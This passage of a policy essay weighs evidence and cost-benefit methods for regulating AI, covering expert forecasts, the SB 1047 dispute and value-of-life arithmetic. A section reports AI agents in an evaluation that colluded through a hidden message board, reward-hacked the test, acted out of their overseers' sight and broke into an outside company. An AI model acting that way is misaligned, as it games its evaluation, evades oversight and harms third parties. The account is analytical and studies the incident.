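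Congress has made one modest start on planning. The defense act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee to study systems more advanced than any that exist, including artificial general intelligence, or AI that roughly equals people across most cognitive tasks. An earlier proposal, Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 2604* (2025), would have named artificial general intelligence in the committee's title. BillTrack50 (2025) summarizes what appears to be the same bill, under which the committee would publish an unclassified report by January 31, 2027 and close at the end of that year. A committee that only writes a report rules out no later choices, so it easily passes the test. But this one answers to the Defense Department, which is an odd place to ask what limits the military should accept, even if it is a natural place to study how AI will change war.

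## How good is the evidence for each kind of risk?

The urgency of a law on superintelligence depends on how likely superintelligence is and how soon it could arrive. Nobody has built it, so lawmakers must rely on forecasts, expert surveys and a few incidents that resemble what they fear. For AI at work, they have payroll records and hiring data, although researchers disagree about what those show.

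### When very capable AI might arrive

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers. It puts the same questions to superforecasters, who have an unusually accurate record of predicting geopolitical events. Panelists take some care over their answers. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and participants wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts.

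*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI strictly, as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation and on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it happens, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters gave the same probability and a median year of 2047.

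The year 2050 is easy to misread because it assumes that AGI arrives this century and is only the midpoint of a range of possible dates. Under that assumption, the median expert gives a 25% chance that AGI comes by 2039 and a 75% chance that it comes by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it arrives this century gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The one-in-five chance within thirteen years is probably more useful to lawmakers, since many laws passed now will still be in force then.

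A system could meet this definition without being superintelligent, because it could outperform nine in ten accountants and still do worse than the best. But the word "every" makes the definition hard to meet. A theorem-proving model that could not manage a small shop would not qualify, even if it had greatly changed science. The panel seems to expect great upheaval without AGI in this sense. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will rank with agriculture or the rise of humans in its effect on society.

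The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists whether most of the panel would one day agree that AGI exists, so that someone could eventually score the answers. It is easy to mistake a forecast of the panel's verdict for a forecast of AGI itself. An outside critic found this kind of error in the institute's first report on the panel, and the institute corrected it, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

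The panel has only a short record on near-term questions, and so far it has underestimated how fast AI would improve. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, measures the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time. That length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The median expert expected eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected them by 2028. Both dates look late, because the best agents already often finish tasks of that length.

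### What people inside an AI company expect

Anthropic published a more optimistic set of forecasts in October. It polled 1,334 of its staff in August, while Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. A second public poll in September found 44%. Staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while American workers expected it to be able to do 28% of theirs.

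Most Anthropic staff also expected American unemployment, now 4.2%, to exceed 12% in 2030, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*. Anthropic's researchers calculated the economic growth implied by each group's answers. The median was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public, compared with actual growth of 2.2% last year. The public's figure is hard to reconcile with their expectation that AI will do about a quarter of their work, so the growth numbers deserve little weight.

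The staff may know more. They often try models before release, which should help them judge the speed of progress. But TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that staff and the public largely agree about the present. About a quarter of each group think today's AI can design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. Nine in ten staff expect AI to be able to do this in 2027, compared with only 38% of the public.

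Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expected it to manage at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never used it and 96% of Anthropic's staff. Experience with AI explains at most part of the gap between Anthropic's staff and the public. Selection could explain much of it, because people who expect little from AI seldom apply to work at Anthropic, and the company's value depends on high expectations.

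### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

In a study published in June 2026, MIT researchers surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasoning and then revise their ratings. After three rounds in late 2025, the experts judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026).

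These numbers are less alarming than they sound because the definition of catastrophe is broad. An event qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina exceeded the $100 billion threshold. If lost wages count, so would 1.5 million people each losing a year's pay of $67,000. In November, the Burning Glass Institute estimated a shortfall of about that many white-collar jobs.

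L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. The Delphi study, whose highest figure was 21.5% according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* (2026), concerns a very different event. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament differs from both because it asked about extinction by 2100.

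| Who estimated | Event | By when | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 272 experts, late 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause a catastrophe, which may be financial | 2030 | 21.5% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | More than 10% |

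The Delphi study doesn't support one legislative agenda over the other. When the experts assumed cost-effective precautions, only five risks stayed above 10%. Two of them were dangerous capabilities and the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks, but another was inequality and unemployment.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate" of the risk, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. They are also easily distorted, and her own article changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030".

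Survey questions about policy don't require researchers to estimate probabilities. In a survey described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. But a researcher might want a slowdown because of job losses or surveillance, so the answers don't measure extinction risk either.

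### What the disagreement tracks

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and found that their beliefs formed two clusters. ("P(doom)" is industry slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The other group saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

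The people who worried least also knew least about AI safety research. Only 21% of respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

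Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from considered disagreement, but the data support this only weakly. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Worry might also lead people to read about safety. When Field gave respondents a short passage to read, their opinions barely changed, though five minutes of reading is a weak test. A skeptic could also argue that worry comes from unfamiliarity, because the most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

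The sample is also small and lopsided. About one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship program that funded the study. Still, the clusters plausibly explain why experts with the same technical training give such different numbers. These experts disagree about what kind of thing a future AI will be, which no benchmark yet measures. They agree on more than you would guess from the public argument, since 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

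### Are the probabilities any use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go through the ways a forecaster could justify these probabilities to a skeptic and reject each of them.

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. AI has never caused an extinction, and nobody can learn from the substitutes people propose, such as extinct animals or the industrial revolution, whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it. A theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that ended civilization, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, know how much rarer larger ones are, and can calculate how much energy would ruin agriculture worldwide. No theory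 describes technological progress or politics as precisely.

A forecaster's good record on elections may not carry over to extinction, and scoring rules barely penalize people who exaggerate the probability of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Their forecasts differ slightly on only one event in a hundred, so the average gap in their scores is around 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001 per forecast. Luck moves individual scores far more than that. Under the common logarithmic score, a judge would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of telling the two apart.

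They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who fear AI are more likely to work on AI safety or take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also sets no limit on the penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, so guessing high is safer. Their broader, political objection is that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and a guess expressed as a percentage does not give them such reasons.

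The scoring argument is strongest for very small probabilities. In their calculation, the number of forecasts required rises with the fourth power of 1 divided by the floor. Raising the floor from 1% to 10% cuts the number from about a hundred million to about ten thousand, which forecasters could collect. So track records can't show whether someone who says 1% should have said one in a million, but they could identify someone who habitually gives a 10% chance to things that almost never happen. The missing reference class would still be a problem.

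Even legislators who refuse to estimate a risk rely on a judgment about it when they vote against a law. Suppose a testing requirement would cost $1 billion and halve the chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. Rejecting it as too expensive makes sense only if the chance of the disaster is below 0.2%. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgment when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. He agreed that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but wanted those policies to help if it is high as well.

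Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people. That is a good reason to demand strong evidence before a ban or a prison sentence, but a weaker reason not to ask a few large companies to report what they find.

Forecasters also defend numbers because words like "unlikely" and "negligible" mean different things to different readers. A number lets people notice that they disagree, and forecasters can update it as events unfold. On the prediction site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. But wars have many precedents, and that question had an answer within weeks. Extinction forecasts have neither precedents nor quick answers, so lawmakers have little reason to care whether the latest figure is 3% or 10%. They have more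 reason to ask what earlier developments the forecaster expects. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of that kind, such as how well AI will perform on a given test or how it will affect the economy.

### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

In August 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to California state senator Scott Wiener to oppose his bill SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for the ability to cause catastrophic harm and to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill the next month.

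In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren supported rules against "demonstrable risks" but argued that the bill concentrated on hypothetical catastrophes and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, sexual deepfakes and lost jobs. The bill relied on tests that had not been standardized, so a developer could not reliably tell whether its model was dangerous, yet its liability depended on the answer. She also expected developers to stop releasing open models if they were held responsible for what others did with them. When Newsom vetoed the bill, she repeated that AI rules should rest on "empirical data" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024).

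Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, denied that the risks were hypothetical. The bill concerned engineered pathogens and attacks on power grids or banks, which OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves named as possible dangers of AI. He wrote that legislators would never pass anything if they waited for standards to become completely clear. He also listed bills on deepfakes, election misinformation and automated discrimination that California was considering at the same time.

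Evidence on pathogens has grown since then. The UK AI Security Institute scores how workable AI-written laboratory instructions are on a ten-point scale. NDTV Profit reports that the scores for bacteriology passed five in 2025 and came close to nine in 2026. Workable instructions are far from enough to make a weapon, which also takes materials and skill.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding strong evidence before any regulation tends to produce inaction, because nobody has to supply the evidence. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report explaining it. Lawyers advise companies not to let engineers put dangers in writing, in case an opposing lawyer finds the memo. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful missions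 contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings before it exploded on its tenth.

Casper and colleagues base their remedy on the difference between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can justify delaying a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because registration, risk assessments, outside testing and incident reports would produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 such measures and found in February 2025 that the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one, a government AI safety institute. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted several.

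They are less fair when they print part of an open letter to Newsom from Lofgren and other members of Congress alongside old arguments against acting on tobacco and climate change, and invite readers to guess which is which. Industries have used calls for more research to stall regulation, but that doesn't make Lofgren wrong about missing tests.

Their own distinction supports much of Lofgren's objection. SB 1047 combined process duties, such as testing, with liability for failing to prevent harm. Her objection is strong against liability that depends on tests nobody has developed, but weak against a duty to test and report, since companies have little reason to improve their tests if they may keep the results private. She also supported the bill's whistleblower protections, which are on the list of 15. The two sides therefore agreed on more than their slogans implied, and the state laws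 that followed mostly kept to what they agreed on.

### From conjecture to observation

For most of the past two years, people who predicted that AI would escape control seemed to be losing the argument, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Then, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

About 1,200 OpenAI agents cooperated through a hidden message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. The OpenAI researchers running the test did not know about the attack as it happened. Afterward, METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, sent three researchers to work on site at OpenAI for six days.

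The agents were taking a cybersecurity evaluation, and METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI would score it. Researchers call this reward hacking, or pursuing a high score in ways the developers never intended. Nobody told the agents to attack another company or to work together. Their behavior roughly matches what safety researchers had predicted for years, that a capable system given a harmless goal might do harmful things to reach it.

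The episode does not show that AI can permanently escape human control. Nothing suggests that the agents wanted power or tried to stop people from shutting them down. They were also taking a hacking test, so attacking the wrong target was a smaller departure from their task than it would be for an agent that books flights. But the outside investigators think that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, so it would be a mistake to treat the break-in as ordinary negligence in containing an experiment, as someone who sees AI as a tool might.

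AI agents have now been observed leaving a test environment, coordinating without permission and harming an outside organization. The more frightening part of the risk, that people would be unable to regain control, is still conjecture.

How much the incident should change someone's mind depends on how surprising it was. One person might put the chance of an eventual loss of control at 1%, and another at 10%. If both think such a break-in is three times as likely when AI is heading that way as when it isn't, the ordinary rules of probability say the first should move to about 3% and the second to 25%. Both are then more worried, but their estimates still differ by a factor of about eight. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, said in September that he now saw a "meaningful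 risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

The break-in lends a little support to both sides of the dispute over evidence. It produced hard evidence while doing only modest harm, and members of Congress quickly cited it in support of new bills, which suggests that waiting for evidence isn't always disastrous. But the harm fell on a company that had no part in the test. The public knows so much about the break-in partly because OpenAI let investigators in, which no state law then in force required.

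### Present harms are disputed too

Lofgren wrote that there was "ample evidence" of discrimination and misinformation by AI. At about the same time, Jacob Helberg, an adviser at Stanford whom Casper and colleagues quote, said there "hasn't been massive evidence" of AI discrimination and called action against it a solution in search of a problem.

Discrimination is hard to document because the people it affects see little of it. A rejected job applicant knows only her own result, while the employer and the software company have everyone's scores. Simple tests, such as checking for slurs, can also miss it. Casper and colleagues explain that developers can train a language model to avoid openly prejudiced statements, but the model still associates different groups with different traits.

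There is a similar gap in the payroll and hiring studies, which find a weak market for some young office workers but reach different conclusions about how much of it AI caused. Lawmakers dealing with present harms usually know that somebody has been hurt and argue about how many people and why. The argument over superintelligence is about whether a loss of control will happen, though lawmakers can be fairly sure it would be terrible.

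More disclosure would narrow the argument about present harms faster than the argument about future risks, because most of the evidence of present harms already exists in company files. A researcher who wants to know whether hiring software discriminates needs access to the employer's records, like the access METR and Redwood had when three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. A rejected applicant can't arrange that kind of investigation on their own.

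## How should a small chance of catastrophe be weighed against a likely, smaller harm?

A legislature with time for only one of two bills may have to weigh slightly lowering the chance of human extinction against preventing the loss of a million jobs. American agencies compare different kinds of harm by converting them into dollars. To value the deaths a rule would prevent, they multiply the number of people at risk by the amount the rule lowers each person's chance of dying, then by an official figure called the value of a statistical life.

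That figure comes from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. In an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency, 100,000 people would each pay $100 for a reduction in risk expected to prevent one death among them over a year. Together they would pay $10 million, the value of one statistical life. It does not measure what people would pay to save a particular person from certain death. Agencies mostly estimate it from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs.

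### Extinction risk and a million jobs

If a law cut the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points, it would prevent an expected 340,000 deaths among 340 million Americans. At $13 million per life, the law would be worth about $4.4 trillion.

*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), by Steven Davis and Till von Wachter, estimates that men who lose a long-held job in a mass layoff lose an average of 1.4 years of their previous pay, in present value, if unemployment is below 6%. If a million workers earning $60,000 a year each lost that much, the total would be $84 billion. A law that cut the risk of extinction by only about 1 in 50,000 would prevent the same amount of expected harm.

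The $13 million figure is slightly out of date. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), updated online, gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million in 2012. Using the newer figure raises the value of the 0.1-point cut to $4.8 trillion and moves the break-even point to about 1 in 57,000, but other changes to the inputs matter more.

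| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk worth as much as the million jobs |
|---|---|
| Official 2025 value of a statistical life | 1 in 57,000 |
| Unemployment above 8%, when workers lose 2.8 years of pay | 1 in 29,000 |
| Extinction ten years away, discounted at 7% a year | 1 in 29,000 |
| Each displaced worker also loses a year of life | 1 in 11,000 |
| All three changes together | 1 in 4,700 |

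The estimate of a lost year of life comes from a 2009 study by Sullivan and von Wachter of experienced men who lost jobs in Pennsylvania. They estimated that a man displaced at 40 would die 1 to 1.5 years earlier. If a year of life is worth $355,000 ($14.2 million divided by the 40 years he might have left), the lost year is worth about four times the lost wages. Discounting would reduce its value, because most of those deaths come decades later.

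The comparison assumes, in the jobs bill's favor, that the bill prevents all of the losses and, in the catastrophe bill's favor, that the catastrophe kills everyone. If the catastrophe instead caused $100 billion in damage, a 0.1-point cut in its chance would be worth only $100 million. A legislator who hears that a law would reduce "catastrophic risk" should therefore ask which catastrophe the speaker means.

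Federal practice is also less settled than a single official figure suggests. The health department uses willingness to pay as well, according to HHS's *Standard RIA Values 2026* (2026). But in January the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the lives its clean-air rules save from fine particles and ozone because it considered its earlier estimates too uncertain, as Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reported. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a paper from the research group Resources for the Future, disputes that reasoning and calls the decision a break with decades of expert guidance. In May the EPA's head told Congress that the agency was working on a better number. If the EPA finds decades of air pollution data too uncertain for a dollar estimate, it would probably not accept one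 for extinction by AI.

### What the sum hides

Nobody can measure whether a law cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 57,000. A highway agency can count deaths before and after a new rule, but if the world survives AI, it will be impossible to tell whether a law helped. Estimates of extinction risk are already doubtful, and estimates of how much a law reduces it are more so, because they require comparing the risk with the law to the risk without it.

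The law might also raise the risk. Strict licensing could push development toward less careful companies abroad, or delay the tools that defend against AI-run attacks. Suppose a legislator thinks a law has a 51% chance of cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average the law cuts the risk by 1 in 50,000, which is worth about $97 billion, more than the wages of the million displaced workers. If she lowers her 51% guess by two points, the same law does about $97 billion of damage on average.

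Delaying advanced AI also means losing its benefits for longer. If it would save 100,000 American lives a year through better medicine, a one-year delay would forgo $1.4 trillion in benefits at the official value of a life. To be worthwhile, that delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 1 in 3,400. This objection is much stronger against a long pause than against a duty to report incidents, which would cause almost no delay.

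The value of a statistical life may not be reliable for a risk reduction this large either. Researchers typically ask about changes in risk of around 1 in 10,000, and a cut of 0.1 percentage points is ten times that. At $14.2 million per life, such a cut is worth $14,200 to each American, or $56,800 to a family of four. Many families could not pay that, whatever they thought of the risk. The official value is more trustworthy near the break-even point, where each person's share is about $250.

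### Pascal's mugging

If a disaster is bad enough, multiplying its harm by a tiny probability still gives an enormous number. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story that Nick Bostrom published in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with many times the money. Pascal doubts him, so the mugger raises the promised reward until handing over the wallet is a good bet even with a tiny chance that the mugger is honest.

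A version of this can arise in AI policy if lawmakers count people who have not been born. In a 2013 article, Bostrom used 10^16 as a cautious estimate of the number of future lives that extinction would prevent. Cutting the probability of extinction by one in 100 million would then save 100 million lives in expectation. At the official value per life, that is worth about $1.4 quadrillion, or almost fifty years of American output. Such a test would justify almost any sacrifice, and almost any bill that a lobbyist claimed would reduce the risk.

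The economic philosophers Shulman and Thornley care a good deal about future generations, but they reject this argument as a guide for governments. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, they say it "overshoots" because it would justify extreme costs to living people for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They recommend basing spending on what present citizens will pay to protect themselves. On that basis, Bostrom's reduction in risk of one in a hundred million saves 3.4 American lives in expectation and is worth about $48 million. A legislature could reasonably spend that much, and the figure does not rise with the number of future people said to be at stake.

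Even with a cap on the stakes, someone might still object that a 1-in-57,000 chance is too small to act on. But ordinary safety rules often cut each person's risk by less. A road rule that saves 340 lives a year is worth $4.8 billion, yet it lowers the average American's annual risk by only one in a million. If legislators ignored all such small changes, they would have to abandon much of traffic and workplace safety law.

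The road rule will almost certainly save somebody, while a law that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million will almost certainly save nobody. Expected value ignores this difference because the expected number of lives saved is the same. Some people think the difference is a reason to give the extinction law less weight. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point to evolutionary theory that suggests giving it more weight, because a population can recover from scattered deaths but not from everyone dying at once.

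For anyone who accepts the experts' estimates, the risk of extinction is too high to be Pascalian (a tiny chance of an enormous loss). But the chance that a particular law would prevent a disaster may still be tiny. The law's sponsors need to explain how it would do so, because a high estimate of the overall risk doesn't show that the law would reduce it.

### Shulman and Thornley's case for spending

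Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. They combine published estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war and get a risk of about 17% over a century, or 1.85% over the next decade. That gives an average American about a 1% chance of dying in such an event within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

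*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* proposes spending up to $400 billion over a decade and estimates that this would cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. With 330 million Americans, each of whom has at least a five-in-nine chance of dying if the catastrophe happens, that saves about 181,500 lives in expectation. At the lowest official value of $7 million per life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year, as if the whole benefit arrived after ten years, reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. The paper's best guess is a cut of 0.5 percentage points, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

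The assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is the weak point because it is a judgment, not a measurement. On the paper's cautious assumptions, the program breaks even if it reduces risk by about 0.06 points, which is about 3% of the paper's 1.85% estimate for the decade. That is easy to believe if the estimate is right, but if the risk is really 0.1%, the program would have to remove more than 60% of it.

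Their case is also only partly about AI. Most of the money would go to pandemic defenses, including a system that looks for new pathogens in wastewater, and no more than $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance. The case for the pandemic spending doesn't depend on a forecast of extinction. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics of that size happen about once a century, so cutting the annual chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the proposed defenses cost. AI has no comparable record of disasters from which to make such an estimate.

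Taken alone, the $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it cut the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000, on the same cautious assumptions. Nobody could verify such a reduction, but research grants are unlikely to do much harm if they fail. The calculation is a much stronger argument for funding safety research than for a ban, which could cost trillions of dollars.

### Jones's model of how much to spend

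The Stanford economist Charles Jones reached much larger sums in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He begins with COVID-19, when Americans gave up almost 4% of a year's output to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of those it threatened. If lives are worth $10 million each, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person.

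In his model people choose between consuming now and spending to lower a one-time risk of extinction at the end of a period, usually ten years. They should keep spending until the last dollar is worth as much in added safety as it would be in consumption. The best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three things:

- how much the risk falls, in percentage terms, when spending rises by 1%
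- the size of the remaining risk
- the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption

Jones's rough figures of 0.01, 1% and 180 multiply to 1.8%. His fuller calculation starts with a 1% risk and assumes that spending could remove up to half of it, and that spending a year's output would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for a decade. For the United States, that is more than $4 trillion a year, and a 0.67% risk would remain.

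Because he did not know the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. But in a third of them it was zero, because the risk was too small or money did too little to reduce it. With his other central assumptions, the best level is zero when the risk is below roughly 0.3% over the decade. The superforecasters who gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100 implied a much lower risk per decade, so under those assumptions their estimate would justify no spending.

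Jones's averages depend on the ranges he chose, such as a risk anywhere between zero and 2% with every value equally likely. His assumption about what the money would achieve is even harder to check. A government that tried to spend trillions on AI safety next year would run out of qualified researchers long before it had spent the money. Jones acknowledged in an interview for Stanford's business school that he could not say exactly what the right number was (Gilson 2026). His model gives good reason to think that the right budget could be far above today's, but much weaker reason to pick a particular percentage.

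### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Jones takes the development of advanced AI for granted, while Growiec and Prettner ask whether a government that cared equally about everyone should allow it. They define "transformative AI" more narrowly than most writers, as AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task. In their main example, this AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year but may also kill everyone immediately.

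The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with relative risk aversion. At a value of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so growth can raise well-being without limit. Above 1, well-being approaches a ceiling. A person close to the ceiling would gain very little from becoming a thousand times richer compared with what they would lose by dying.

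In Growiec and Prettner's model, a planner with risk aversion of 1 accepts up to a 45% chance of extinction. At 1.5, which they consider realistic, the limit is 0.28%. This sensitivity is the paper's most useful result because empirical estimates of risk aversion lie on both sides of 1.

The exact limits deserve less trust. The formula behind them needs a level of consumption at which life is worth no more than death, and the published figures match a calculation in which people today consume about 47,000 times that level. Setting that level at one dollar a year gives roughly this ratio. Setting it at $1,000 a year, close to the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, gives very different answers.

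| Relative risk aversion | Highest acceptable chance of extinction, as published | With a minimum of $1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.2% |

The higher minimum isn't clearly right, because very poor people value their lives too. But using it changes the figure in the middle row thirtyfold, so the result depends heavily on an assumption that few readers would notice.

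Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much people would pay to eliminate the risk. Even with risk aversion of 1, their planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. They may be right, but this figure doesn't establish it, because no amount of spending can buy complete safety. The right budget depends on how much the next billion dollars would reduce the risk, which Jones tried to model.

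Their planner must also choose between building the technology and never building it. A commentary on an earlier Jones paper about the same gamble, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds the possibilities of pausing to work on safety and of growth without advanced AI. Both additions weaken the case for accepting a high risk, because the government no longer has to gamble now to get richer.

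### Weitzman and fat tails

These calculations all use a single number for the chance of disaster. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that this can hide most of the danger when the probability distribution has a "fat tail", meaning that very large losses are rare but far more likely than under a bell curve.

Suppose the chance of losing at least $1 trillion is 1%, and the chance halves each time the loss doubles. Losses of $2 to $4 trillion are half as likely as losses of $1 to $2 trillion but twice as large, so they add the same amount to the average loss. Each further doubling adds that amount again, so the average grows without limit. If losses instead followed a bell curve, the chance would fall so fast that the largest losses would add almost nothing.

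Weitzman argued that analysts should expect a fat tail when there are few past cases, because they don't know how widely outcomes vary. He combined this with the usual assumption that a dollar matters more and more as people approach destitution. His result, known as the dismal theorem, was that society should be willing to give up an unlimited amount of present consumption to be a little better off in the worst future.

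Climate economist William Nordhaus replied that Weitzman's theorem holds only under special conditions, including that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption falls to zero. People don't behave as if it does, since they accept small risks of death for modest rewards whenever they drive to a shop. Robert Pindyck showed in 2011 that if that value has a limit, a thin-tailed risk can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. Weitzman thought any practical analysis needed some cap on the loss, but pointed out that the answer then depends heavily on where the analyst sets it.

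If only living people count, the loss from an AI catastrophe has a limit. At the official value per life, the deaths of all Americans would be a loss of about $4.8 quadrillion. Because the loss is finite, Weitzman's theorem doesn't prove that lawmakers should pay any price for safety. But his more modest point, that the worst cases can account for most of the expected loss, still holds. A committee that plans only for the most likely outcome could therefore ignore most of what it should worry about.

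Pindyck and Ian Martin argue in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that a society facing several possible disasters can't judge each one separately, because paying to avert the first leaves it poorer when it considers the second. It may be right not to try to prevent some of them, even if every prevention program passes a cost-benefit test on its own. Advocates for laws on AI, pandemics and climate change are to some extent competing for the same money.

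### Precaution

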